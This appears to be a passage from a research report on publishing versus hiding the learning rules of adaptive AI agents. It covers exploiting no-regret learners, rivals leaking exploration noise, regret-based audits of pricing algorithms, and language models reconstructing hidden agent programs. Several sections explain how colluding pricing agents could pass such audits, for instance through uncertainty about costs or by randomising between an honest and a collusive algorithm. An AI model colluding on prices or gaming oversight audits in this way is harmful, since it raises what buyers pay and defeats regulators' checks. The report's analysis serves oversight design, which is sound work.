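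Some developers may not need a rule with low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* constructs games against rules with high swap regret, but these games give the exploiter $2^N$ actions when the learner has $N$, so a learner with ten actions would face an exploiter with 1,024. The result doesn't establish whether a rule with high swap regret is unsafe in the particular market where an agent works.

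Making the rule safe to know is harder when one "action" is a whole plan, such as what to bid for every value an item might have. The number of plans becomes very large, and according to Hartline, ordinary no-swap-regret isn't enough to prevent manipulation in such games. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) reports that no efficient method can minimise full swap regret over such plans, but that efficient methods can minimise a weaker measure, profile swap regret, and that keeping this measure low is enough to stop a strategic opponent. Developers can therefore probably overcome this obstacle, but they can't just use the textbook rule.

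I find a different gap more worrying for a policy of publication. The ceiling at $V$ protects one learner facing one exploiter, but a developer typically deploys many copies of an agent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* proves that an exploiter can manipulate two learners *jointly* even though each runs the Blum–Mansour rule. In the example, both learners want to match the exploiter, and the exploiter earns a point whenever the two learners differ. If it alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, both learners stay close to even odds. They draw their actions independently, so they differ about half the time. If the exploiter instead committed to a mix that leaned either way, both learners would settle on the same action and it would earn nothing. (At exactly even odds the learners are indifferent, and its payoff depends on how they break the tie.)

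### Menus, and a rule that does better

A no-swap-regret rule can also be the wrong choice for the learner, even with one opponent and unlimited time. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) shows this by describing a rule by the outcomes it allows. A table of how often each pair of actions occurred over a long game is enough to work out both players' average payoffs. The rule's *menu* is the set of all such tables that an opponent can bring about, as closely as it likes, by some sequence of play. An opponent who knows the rule picks the table it likes best.

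All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu. It consists of every opponent mix paired with a best reply by the learner, together with all averages of such pairs. The menu of every other no-regret rule includes all of these and possibly more. A developer who announces "some no-swap-regret rule" has therefore told a rival everything that matters in the long run, and hiding the settings would protect nothing further.

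Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that no rule does at least as well as a no-swap-regret rule against every opponent and substantially better against some. In some games, another rule does improve on exponential weights in this way. But even a rule that can't be improved on in this way may not be the best one against the opponent the learner actually meets. Their follow-up, *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025), gives a small game as an example. Each cell lists the learner's payoff first, and I have used 0.1 for a number that only needs to be small.

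| | Opponent: R | Opponent: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner: A** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Learner: B** | 7.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 |
| **Learner: C** | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

Both players would like (C, R). But if the opponent plays R, the learner's best reply is B, which gives it 0.1 more than C and leaves the opponent with nothing. A no-swap-regret learner would learn to play B, so the opponent plays S throughout, the learner answers with A, and the payoffs are 3 and 1.

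Suppose the learner publishes a different rule, which alternates between (C, R) and (A, S) and switches permanently to a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent ever departs from this schedule. On the schedule, the learner averages 5 and the opponent 2. The opponent keeps to it because leaving would reduce its payoff to 1. The learner gains two points a round by accepting swap regret of 0.05 a round, which arises because B would have been slightly better whenever it played C. It has no ordinary regret, since the best fixed action, B, would have averaged 4.6.

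Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show how to find the best no-regret rule when the learner knows which types of opponent it may meet and how likely each is, but not which one it is facing. Their method first computes each type's Stackelberg value, since the type can always get that much from the fallback rule. It then assigns each type an outcome table to maximise the learner's expected payoff under three conditions: the learner has no regret in any table, no type prefers another type's table to its own, and each type gets at least its Stackelberg value. These conditions are linear, so a standard linear program solves the problem. With three learner actions, two opponent actions and five types, the program has thirty variables.

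The published rule then lets the opponent choose a table, follows the matching schedule, and falls back on a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent cheats. This works only if opponents know the rule, because an opponent who hadn't read it would have no reason to play R. In this model, secrecy would lower the learner's payoff. But the model assumes that both sides know the learner's payoffs and that the learner has the right list of opponent types.

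### A ceiling is not a fair share

The Stackelberg value $V$ limits what a counterpart can gain by steering, but it can still leave the learner with very little. For example, a counterpart might demand either 5 or 9 out of 10 points in each round, and the learner accepts or refuses. If the learner refuses, both get nothing. A counterpart that commits to demanding 9 gets 9, because the learner does better by accepting 1 point than by refusing, so $V$ is 9. A no-swap-regret learner then ends up with about 1 point a round and no regret.

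Switching to another no-regret rule won't help, since every such rule offers the no-swap-regret menu, which includes "demand 9, accept". To hold out for 5, the learner must be willing to refuse demands for 9, and so to have regret for as long as the counterpart keeps making them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also study rules without the no-regret condition. They can efficiently compute a nearly optimal one if the game is small or there are few types of opponent, but they prove that checking whether a learner can hold a list of opponent types to given payoffs is NP-hard in general. A learner that refuses bad offers also gives up its worst-case protection, and it benefits only if the counterpart believes it will keep refusing.

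### What the publisher still has to hide

In Kerckhoffs's scheme the key stays secret. For an adaptive agent the nearest equivalent is its random draws, and Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, show what happens when they leak. Their learner sees only its own cost, so it explores by making small random changes to its action. From its current action $x_1$ it tries $x_1 + \delta\mu_1$, where $\mu_1$ is a random direction and $\delta$ a small distance, observes the cost $J_1$, and updates by

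$$x_1 \leftarrow x_1 - \eta\,\frac{n}{\delta}\,J_1\,\mu_1$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities it controls. (A final adjustment keeps the action within its permitted range.) If a direction turns out to be costly, the learner moves away from it. On average this is a step downhill, provided that nobody else's actions are correlated with $\mu_1$.

Now let a rival receive a noisy hint about $\mu_1$ before it acts. Suppose the learner is a firm that tries slightly higher or lower output at random. If the rival floods the market whenever the firm tries more, the firm finds that higher output loses money and learns to produce less. In the general model the rival adds $c\delta$ times its hint to its own action, and the learner's average estimate of its gradient becomes

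$$\nabla_1 J_1 + c\,\Gamma^{\top}\nabla_2 J_1$$

plus an error that shrinks with $\delta$. The matrix $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the hint reflects the true draw. The second term is the rival's own effect on the learner's cost, which the learner mistakes for the effect of its own action, and it doesn't shrink when the learner explores more cautiously.

Tang and colleagues prove that, if $c$ is not too large, the two players settle close to a new equilibrium as quickly as known methods find the honest one. They also give conditions under which the rival can choose $c$ to lower its own cost. In their numerical example, two players divide demand between two shared resources, and the rival gets a noisy hint in 75% of rounds. The rival's cost falls by about 1.15, from roughly −8.1 (negative costs are gains). When I put the published equilibria into the learner's cost formula, the learner's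 cost rises by about 0.8.

The results cover games with a single, well-behaved equilibrium, and in those games the attack is easy to prevent. It needs a hint about the *current* draw, so in simulation it failed when the hint arrived one round late, when the learner privately flipped the sign of its draw at random, and when the learner drew again after the leak. A developer could therefore give overseers, or even the public, a log of past draws. But the seed of the random-number generator has to stay secret, because anyone who has it can compute future draws. A developer should also avoid markets where the rival sees the agent's move before making its own, because seeing that move can be enough of a hint.

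Noise in what the learner observes might also protect it from exploitation, which would let a developer publish the rule without much worry. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, test this idea for zero-sum games. The learner uses follow-the-regularised-leader with a published update rule, but random errors distort its running totals, and its step size shrinks over time as $t^{-\rho}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The exploiter knows the payoffs and the rule but never sees the errors. They ask how much the exploiter can earn above the value of the game in $T$ rounds.

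| Exploiter's method | What it takes advantage of | Surplus over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one fixed strategy | Bad actions the learner hasn't dropped yet | Bounded, under mild conditions |
| Drift slightly from a safe strategy | Where the learner settles among equally good replies | At least of order $T^{\rho}$, if the average reply is exploitable |
| Alternate between two mixes | The learner's reaction to each change | At least of order $T^{1-\rho}$, if the learner stays responsive |

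Noise therefore doesn't stop an active exploiter. Passive play earns little because the step size shrinks, and the same bound holds without noise. At the usual setting, $\rho = 1/2$, both active methods earn on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, as they would without noise. Over a million rounds that is about a thousand points, up to a constant factor, or a thousandth of a point per round. I think this mildly favors publication, since the loss per round in a zero-sum game is small either way. Hiding the settings would hinder the drifting method, which relies on the step-size schedule and a good estimate of the learner's average reply.

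Noise does cut the surplus in one case. If errors accumulate and the step size shrinks slowly ($\rho < 1/2$), the errors swamp the learner's totals, and at any given time it plays one action almost exclusively. In matching pennies the alternating method then earns only about $\sqrt{T}$, which for $\rho = 1/4$ and a million rounds is on the order of 1,000 instead of roughly 32,000. But this result assumes an exploiter that fixes its moves in advance. One that watched the learner would soon notice that it kept playing heads, so I wouldn't advise a developer to rely on that kind of noise.

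The objective doesn't fit the analogy with a key so well, because an exploiter who knows an agent's update formula can often infer the agent's payoffs from its moves, as Zhang and colleagues showed. Those payoffs are what the exploiter needs to reach $V$. A developer can publish the rule and disclose the objective only to overseers, but this is still overseer-only disclosure, applied to less information.

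### A readable rule as a promise

So far, this report has treated publishing the learning rule as a risk the learner must withstand. But publication also made the learner better off in the game with the alternating schedule, and there is a broader argument from cooperation that it can benefit the learner.

*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) shows how cooperation breaks down when agents can't read one another's rules. It covers rules that use only an agent's own past actions and payoffs, as a controller for one turbine in a wind farm might. Some of these rules lead a group to the highest total payoff if everyone follows them. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 0.5 each and mutual defection 0.2 each, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and its victim 0, so the total is highest when both cooperate.

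Now one player runs the same rule but feeds it false payoffs, entering 0.9 for 0.8, 0.02 for 0.5 and 0.01 for 0.2. The total appears to be 0.52 when both cooperate and 0.9 when only this player defects, so the pair settles on the second outcome and the cheat gets 0.8. Shah and Marden prove that every rule of this type that maximises the total has the same weakness in some game. An agent that sees only its own payoffs can't detect the cheat. Shah and Marden suggest that robust cooperation may require communication or coordination.

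Reading the other agent's code would be one way to detect it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses a one-shot game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's text before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 0.5. A player who submits anything else against it meets defection and gets at most 0.2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single game, but only if both programs are readable.

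Comparing texts is brittle, because one extra space would prevent cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) uses simulation. With a small probability the program cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If that probability is 5%, two such programs go through about twenty nested simulations on average before one of them cooperates outright and ends the chain. Simulation seems the most plausible approach for a neural network, because very little can be proved about one. But it requires the counterpart to have a copy it can run, including the weights. This kind of disclosure supports the strongest promises but is also the most dangerous,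 because a runnable copy would be so useful to an exploiter.

Readability also doesn't guarantee a fair bargain, because a player can use a published rule to make a threat as easily as a promise. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that includes an equilibrium in which one player defects 60% of the time, the other always cooperates, and they earn 0.68 and 0.2 respectively.

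Whether the promise works depends on how reliably others can observe it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, argued that even slight doubt could destroy the promise's value. In his example, a leader picks S or C, and a follower then picks S or C.

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader picks S, the follower answers S, and the leader gets 5. Now suppose the follower sees the wrong choice 1% of the time. If the leader were certain to pick S, the follower would treat any sighting of C as an error and still answer S, so the leader could switch to C and earn 6. The only equilibrium without randomisation is therefore (C, C), where the leader gets 4, the same as if the follower had seen nothing.

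Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. With a 1% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower answers S whenever it sees S, and about 49% of the time when it sees C. The leader averages 4.99, so it keeps almost all of its advantage. Bagwell's equilibrium still exists, and van Damme and Hurkens had to argue separately that theirs is the one to expect.

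In *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, Maggi (1999) restores the advantage in a different way. If the leader has private information, such as its own costs, the follower can't know beforehand what the leader will do and so has to respond to what it observes. Owners of AI agents usually have such information, so I think this argument applies well to them. In *Perfect versus Imperfect Observability*, Huck and Müller (2000) tested a similar game in the laboratory and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

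A small chance of misreading a published learning rule is therefore probably not a serious problem. A bigger problem is that the developer may run a different rule. Braverman and Garg's screening example shows why this can be tempting. Suppose applicants with a score of 50 or more are qualified, and the effort of raising a score by one point offsets a third of the benefit of acceptance. If the screener publishes a cutoff of 50, applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores to reach it. If it instead publishes chances of acceptance of 1/3 at 49, 2/3 at 50 and certainty from 51, nobody gains by raising their score. But once everyone has reported honestly, the screener does better by ignoring the published chances and accepting exactly those at 50 or above. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation arises whenever a published randomised rule is more accurate than every deterministic one.

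An agent's owner faces the same temptation to abandon the published rule once a counterpart has relied on it, so publication works as a promise only if something binds the owner to the rule. The counterpart doesn't need to see the whole rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, it needs to know only that the agent will cooperate with a cooperator. A developer who could prove this while keeping the rest of the rule secret would get much of the benefit of publishing it.

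## The case for auditing conduct and leaving the rule secret

An overseer might not need the learning rule if it can judge an agent by its conduct. The developer would then keep the rule secret from everyone, so no auditor could leak it. The agent would keep a record of its decisions and their results, and the overseer would check that record against a standard of good conduct.

Researchers have taken this idea furthest for price-setting software, which can arrive at high prices without any agreement between the sellers. In a simulation by Calvano and colleagues, two sellers used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. They usually captured about 70% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, as Nisan and Zerah recount in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026). The programs never made an explicit agreement, which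 is what US courts generally look for.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a statistical test of the seller's own sales data. They argue that reading the source code requires costly experts, risks leaking trade secrets and reveals little if the program is a deep neural network. Simulated tests cover only a tiny part of the situations a pricing program may face, and a program can be designed to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's emissions software was.

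### How the audit works

The test rests on the idea that a seller who responds as profitably as it can to the market isn't colluding. A colluding seller holds its price above the level that would earn it the most, given what the others charge, so it could gain by changing. *Calibrated regret* measures that gain:

$$R(c) = \max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi^t}\Big[(\sigma(p)-c)\,x^t(\sigma(p))-(p-c)\,x^t(p)\Big]$$

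Here $c$ is the seller's cost per unit, $\pi^t$ gives its probability of choosing each price in round $t$, and $x^t(p)$ is the demand it would face at price $p$. This is swap regret per round, where the actions are prices and $\sigma$ assigns each price a replacement. Because swap regret evaluates each price only on the rounds when the seller chose it, a hotel can charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher, without penalty.

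The audit has four steps.

1. In every round the seller logs its price probabilities, the price it drew and the demand it saw. The auditor doesn't need the code, the competitors' prices or the exact cost, only a range for the cost.
2. The auditor estimates demand at prices the seller didn't charge. If a price had a 1% chance of being drawn and was drawn, each sale at that price counts as 100 sales. In rounds when the seller drew another price, the estimate for this one is zero. Single estimates are wild, but they are right on average.
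3. The auditor computes the regret at each cost in the range and keeps the lowest figure, which is the explanation most favourable to the seller.
4. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target level of regret, and otherwise fails.

The margin grows as the seller experiments less, so a seller can't pass by providing too little data. In this first version, the seller needs to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. A developer can adapt an existing rule to do this by having the agent occasionally pick a price at random, which slightly reduces profit.

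### An audit with three prices

The market in this example comes from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025). Two sellers with zero costs can each charge 1, 2 or 3, and in the competitive equilibrium both charge 2. The audited seller charges 1 for 100,000 rounds and then 3 for 110,000 rounds, except that it tries each of the other two prices 1% of the time.

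In the second stretch, price 2 comes up about 1,100 times and sells about 677 times. Each sale counts as 100, which makes 67,700 sales in 110,000 rounds, or 0.615 a round, for a profit of 1.23 a round. The other entries come from the same calculation, using average sales.

| Rounds | Usual price | Profit at price 1 | Profit at price 2 | Profit at price 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | 1 | 0.385 | 0.300 | 0.385 |
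| Next 110,000 | 3 | 0.795 | 1.230 | 1.155 |

When the seller charged 1, no other price would have earned more. When it charged 3, it would have earned 0.075 more by charging 2. It charged 3 in 11 of every 21 rounds, so its calibrated regret is about 0.039 (the experiments add less than 0.001). With $r = 0.015$ the limit is 0.03, so the seller fails even before the auditor adds the margin.

An auditor who didn't know the cost would reach the same verdict. If the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3, charging 3 in the second stretch would look almost right, but charging 1 in the first would now look like a mistake, and the total would still be about 0.04.

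The seller's *ordinary* regret is zero. The seller earned 0.788 a round on average, the same as it would have earned by always charging 3 and slightly more than by always charging 2. It would therefore have passed an audit based on ordinary regret.

### How the seller came to charge 3

The audited seller used a mean-based rule, and the other seller steered it there by charging 1 in the first stretch and 3 in the second. This plan resembles "Top, then Bottom" in Deng and colleagues' game. In the first stretch, price 2 fell 8,500 points behind price 3. It then gained 0.075 points a round, so it needed about 113,000 rounds to catch up, but the record ends after 110,000.

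Both sellers did better than in the competitive equilibrium. The steering seller averaged 1.26 instead of 1.23 and the other 0.79 instead of 0.77, while buyers paid 2.05 on average instead of 2. The steering seller has no ordinary regret either. Hartline and colleagues prove that this plan works against every mean-based rule in this market, so a regulator who required only low ordinary regret would approve both sellers. Both fail the calibrated test, where the steering seller's regret is about 0.074.

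### The pessimistic estimate

The 2025 paper also drops the requirement that sellers try every price. If the seller had no chance of charging a given price in a round, the auditor assumes the highest demand at that price that fits the data. Because demand can't rise with price, this is the estimated demand at the nearest lower price the seller might have charged, or a certain sale if there is no such price. The auditor then computes regret as before. Hartline and colleagues prove that any other method that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret must be at least as strict.

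This helps a shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00, because the auditor assumes it missed only a cent per sale. It helps much less when prices are far apart. In the three-price market, a seller that always charged the competitive price of 2 against a rival doing the same would make 0.385 sales a round. The auditor would have to assume that it could have sold as many at 3, so its regret would be at least 0.385 whatever cost the auditor assumed. Honest sellers in such a market still have to experiment.

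A second change matters more for secrecy. A rival who obtained the log of price probabilities could work out an exponential-weights seller's payoffs from the changes between rounds, as Zhang and colleagues showed. Hartline and colleagues show that the auditor can instead estimate the probabilities from how often each price appears in a window of nearby rounds, provided the rule changes its probabilities slowly. They leave open how to test that condition from the data, so for now the auditor would have to learn something about the learning rate, one of the settings the developer wanted to hide.

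### What a pass reveals about manipulation

Since calibrated regret is swap regret, a seller that passes the audit has also shown some resistance to exploiters without disclosing its rule. According to Hartline's review, an exploiter's average payoff is at most $V + Cr$, where $V$ is the Stackelberg value, $r$ is the learner's swap regret per round, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the game.

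The constant can be large. In one of his examples, the exploiter earns 1 if the learner plays Left and nothing if it plays Right, while the learner earns nothing from Left and a tiny amount, say 0.01, from Right. A learner that always plays Left then has a regret of only 0.01, yet the exploiter earns 1 a round even though $V$ is 0. A learner that passes the audit has therefore lost only a limited amount, but the exploiter may have gained far more.

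An exploiter can also get $V$ itself from a seller with a perfect record. Suppose the steering seller in the three-price market flips a fair coin each round to choose between charging 1 and charging 3. The other seller's best reply is to charge 3, which earns it 0.770 on average, against 0.765 for charging 2. By charging 3, it has no regret and passes the audit. The coin-flipper earns 1.36 a round instead of 1.23, and buyers pay about 2.13 instead of 2. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a seller with low calibrated regret can end up charging high prices in this way. Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch the steering seller. It would here, because the coin-flipper gives up almost a full point whenever it charges 1. But that protects buyers only if the auditor has authority over both sellers, which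 it may not have when one agent's owner is abroad or anonymous.

An audit also covers only the seller's conduct against opponents it has met, so a seller running exponential weights can pass every audit while no rival tries to exploit it and still be vulnerable to the first one that does.

### Audits or bans

Some lawmakers have preferred to restrict the algorithms themselves. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024, and a bill in the US Senate would limit how pricing algorithms exchange information. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues that a ban on all implicit information exchange would also outlaw good learning.

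Hartline and colleagues start their proof with a player who has three actions. These yield ½, −1 and 0 per round in the first half of the game, and −1, 1 and 0 in the second. No single action earns more than 0 overall. A player with no swap regret must take the first action throughout the first half, drop it within a quarter of the game after the change, and then take the second. It therefore earns at least a quarter of a point per round on average. It can beat every fixed action only because its choices track the changing conditions, so those choices carry valuable information. The proof then constructs games in which another learner, running a common rule such as exponential weights, creates the same kind of change.

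These worst-case games are evidence against a blanket ban on information exchange, though they don't show that it is harmless in a real rental market. The paper argues for tests on deployment data, with legal protection for algorithms that pass and closer scrutiny of vendors who serve several competitors.

### Objections and replies

An audit finds high prices only after buyers have paid them. Hartline and colleagues would require sellers to keep passing audits, which limits how long the harm can last. In Chassang and Ortner's (2023) more preventive approach, the seller attaches a monitoring program to its pricing algorithm so that the combination has low regret. The regulator would then check the monitoring program and could leave the pricing rule secret.

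Frequent audits are difficult because the test needs very long records. The 2025 paper's sufficient number of rounds is

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^{2}$$

for $k$ prices up to $\bar p$, an error chance of $\alpha$ and a smallest price probability of $\underline\pi$. With three prices, 1% experiments, $r = 0.015$ and a 5% chance of error, that is 43 billion rounds. (The proof appears to need four times as many.) At a thousand offers a second, the seller would need about 500 days.

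Much of this length comes from worst-case mathematics. An ordinary standard-error calculation gives an uncertainty in the example's 0.039 of about 0.025 for the 210,000 rounds and 0.004 for ten million. A large online marketplace could supply ten million rounds, but a firm that negotiates fifty contracts a year could not. More experiments would shorten the record needed, but they reduce profit and themselves count as regret.

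Colluding sellers can pass the audit if the auditor doesn't know their costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, which mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the seller passed. These comparisons leave out the error margin, which would be about 150 with 19 prices and a million rounds, so no seller could have passed if it were included. The auditor can narrow the range of possible costs by investigating the firm's real costs or by requiring software vendors to log the costs that sellers enter. Either way, the auditor again holds a secret that could leak.

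The most serious objection for overseers of AI agents is that the audit covers one run, not the rule. Suppose a seller tosses a coin before the first round to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or an honest one. If the toss selects the honest one, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues accept this. They prove that no test of the data alone can reliably estimate the regret of the algorithm as a whole, and they argue that the law should judge outcomes anyway. That is a reasonable answer for a competition authority, which can fine a firm after the fact, but a poor one where a single failure could do irreversible harm. In that case, the overseer has a much stronger case for inside access.

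### Good conduct outside pricing

The method also depends on features of pricing that most other work lacks. A seller chooses from a short list of prices, each choice quickly produces a measurable result, and the auditor knows the seller's objective except for one number, the cost. These conditions don't hold for an agent that negotiates contracts or manages a research project.

Calibrated regret would be the wrong standard for many such agents even if auditors could measure it, because it penalises any agent that gives up an immediate gain for a later one. That penalty makes sense in pricing, where a seller that passes up profit today to keep its rival's price high is colluding. But a strict auditor would also penalise the learner in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' alternating-schedule game, which accepted a little swap regret to keep a profitable bargain.

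Nisan and Zerah propose a weaker standard for any game with finitely many actions. An agent is *domination-avoiding* if it almost never takes an action that has done worse than some alternative in nearly every round so far. All no-swap-regret rules meet this standard, and so does exponential weights. When such agents play one another, they almost stop using any action that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove, which in the standard two-seller market leaves only prices close to the competitive one. Ordinary no-regret rules don't guarantee this, and Nisan and Zerah construct some that sustain arbitrarily high prices.

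Q-learning agents fall outside this class because they plan ahead. They can learn that a price cut today leads to low profits later, and so avoid it. Nisan and Zerah call this the main limitation of their result, and it applies to any agent that can accept a loss now for a gain later. Nobody has yet written the standard needed to tell a patient agent's collusion from its legitimate cooperation.

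## Whether rivals can work out a hidden rule from play

A secret learning rule protects an agent only until a rival works it out from the agent's behaviour, whether the developer tells only overseers or tells no one. How long that takes depends on what the rival already knows. If the developer has published the family of learning rules and hidden one setting, a single well-chosen test may reveal that setting.

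### Finding the memory length

The follow-the-leader agent in the alternating game plays whichever of a and b is more common in its memory, and c if they are tied. Suppose the developer hides the memory length, and the exploiter knows only that it is at most 50 rounds. The exploiter plays a for 50 rounds, which fills the memory with a's whatever its length, and then plays b until the agent stops playing a.

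| Memory length | Round of the b stretch in which the learner first changes | New action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | b |
| 2 | 2 | c |
| 3 | 3 | b |
| 4 | 3 | c |
| 49 | 26 | b |
| 50 | 26 | c |

Each length gives a different result, so the exploiter identifies the length within 76 rounds. It loses at most 50 points by testing. It can then earn at least half a point per round, which makes up the loss within about a hundred rounds.

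### Choosing from a list of rules

Ahmadi and colleagues consider an exploiter that doesn't know the family either. It has a list $F$ of candidate rules, one of which is the learner's. All the candidates respond only to how often the exploiter played each action in the last $m$ rounds. The list can also include uncertainty about the objective, since the same formula with two different payoff tables counts as two candidates.

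If the candidates are deterministic, the exploiter can find the right one by elimination. It plays $m$ actions chosen so that at least two of the remaining candidates would reply differently, and the actual reply rules out at least one of them. This takes at most on the order of $m\,|F|$ rounds. With 20 candidates and a memory of 50, the exploiter needs at most 19 tests of 50 rounds each, or 950 rounds.

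That is a worst case, in which each test removes only one candidate. If each test removed about half of the remaining candidates, five tests would be enough, and the exploiter would finish in about 250 rounds. Even 950 rounds would take less than a second for an agent making a thousand offers a second, but 19 years for a firm negotiating fifty contracts a year.

A randomised rule is harder to identify, because a single reply can't rule out any candidate. Suppose that after a certain history one candidate plays b half the time and another plays it 60% of the time. The exploiter needs about 265 observations to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way. It can avoid rebuilding the history for each observation by repeating the same 50 actions in a loop. This keeps the counts in the learner's memory constant, so every round gives a fresh observation, and the test takes about 315 rounds.

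The algorithm that Ahmadi and colleagues analyse for randomised rules skips identification altogether.

1. For each candidate, the exploiter works out a plan of $2m$ rounds. The first $m$ rounds set up the learner's memory, and the last $m$ earn as much as possible from a learner in that condition.
2. It treats the plans like slot machines with unknown average payouts. It tries them all, notes what each one earns in its second half, and increasingly repeats the better ones. (Statisticians call this a bandit problem, and standard methods exist for it.)

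The exploiter never has to decide which rule it is facing. If the same plan works against two candidate rules, it can use that plan without knowing which one is correct.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the exploiter's expected total is at least half of what it could have earned by knowing the rule, minus an amount of order $\sqrt{|F|\,m\,T} + m$. The guarantee is only half because the exploiter can count on earning in only every second stretch of $m$ rounds. With 20 rules and a memory of 50, each plan takes 100 rounds, so a million rounds allow 10,000 trials, or 500 per plan on average. The amount subtracted is about 32,000 points. If a fully informed exploiter could earn half a point per round, or 500,000 points in total, the uninformed one can expect at least roughly 218,000.

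Over 10,000 rounds, the exploiter has only five trials per plan. The deduction then exceeds half the optimum, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee rises above zero at around 16,000 rounds, or later if the constant factor left out of these figures is large.

The result requires payoffs between 0 and 1 and a "blank" action that earns both players nothing and clears the learner's memory when the exploiter plays it $m$ times. A rival could perhaps clear a pricing agent's memory of it by staying out of the market for a while, but the agent would keep learning from other firms in the meantime. The method also fails against an agent that never forgets. In Ahmadi and colleagues' experiments the exploiter always knew the rule, so only a proof supports the method for unknown rules.

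All of this is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem that no exploiter succeeds against every no-regret rule, because a finite list leaves out nearly all the rules their proof can draw on. A developer who picks a rule from a textbook is in effect choosing from a list that rivals can write down themselves.

### Rebuilding a hidden program

A developer might instead write a rule that isn't on anyone's list. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can reconstruct such a program by watching it play. It used 75 programs that language models had written for a coding tournament, 15 for each of five games: poker, the snake game BattleSnake, the territory game Halite, and the robot battles RoboCode and RobotRumble. The programs were 29 to 443 lines long.

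Twelve models each tried to write a program that behaved like the hidden one. In each of five rounds, each model received records of 20 new games between the hidden program and various opponents, and could write up to five opponents of its own to provoke informative behaviour. Rahmani and colleagues then put the reconstruction and the original in the same situations and measured how far apart their actions were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In poker, for example, a bet of 90 chips counts as close to a bet of 100, while folding counts as completely different.

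The models started from a simple working program. The best of the twelve, GPT-5, closed 72% of the distance between that program and the hidden one, and the weakest, GPT-oss-120b, closed 34%. Complete recovery was rare, and the model that came closest to it most often closed at least 99% of the distance for 7 of the 75 programs. Poker was the easiest game despite its hidden cards, and most models closed more than 60% of the distance.

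A rival could afford many such runs. A run with GPT-5.5 cost between $7 and $13, and one with GPT-5 between $1 and $3. Gemma-4 31B, a small open model, closed 51% of the distance for six cents. GPT-5.5 did better with more effort, closing 83% when it worked in OpenAI's Codex coding tool with its reasoning set to high. The published figures are therefore better read as what a rival could achieve cheaply than as an upper limit.

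Programs that won more games were about as easy to reconstruct as the others (the correlation was 0.10), so writing a better player did not help a developer hide its rule. The comparison between individual programs is rough, however, because in three of the five games, repeating a run with the same model changed the result about as much as changing the target did.

Active probing added little when Rahmani and colleagues compared runs with and without it for four models in five games. It improved the reconstruction in 16 of the 20 combinations, but by an average of only 0.013 on the scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained 0.052 and GPT-5 gained 0.013, while the two weaker models gained almost nothing. A useful probe has to put the hidden program in situations where the model's current guess might be wrong. The stronger models wrote opponents designed to survive long enough to reach varied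 situations, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often submitted one that stood still.

A rival that learns nearly as much by watching an agent deal with others as by testing it directly never appears in the agent's records, so the developer can't use those records to detect it. The rival still needs interactions it can observe. Posted prices are public, but only the parties see a private negotiation, and few rivals would see the complete record of situations and actions that the benchmark supplied.

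### What a reconstruction is worth

Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether an imperfect copy helps a rival to win. A challenger model wrote a program to beat a hidden one. In each of five rounds, it played 30 games, saw the results, and revised its program. One group of challengers knew only the rules of the game. Another also received the reconstructed code, and a third received the hidden program's true code.

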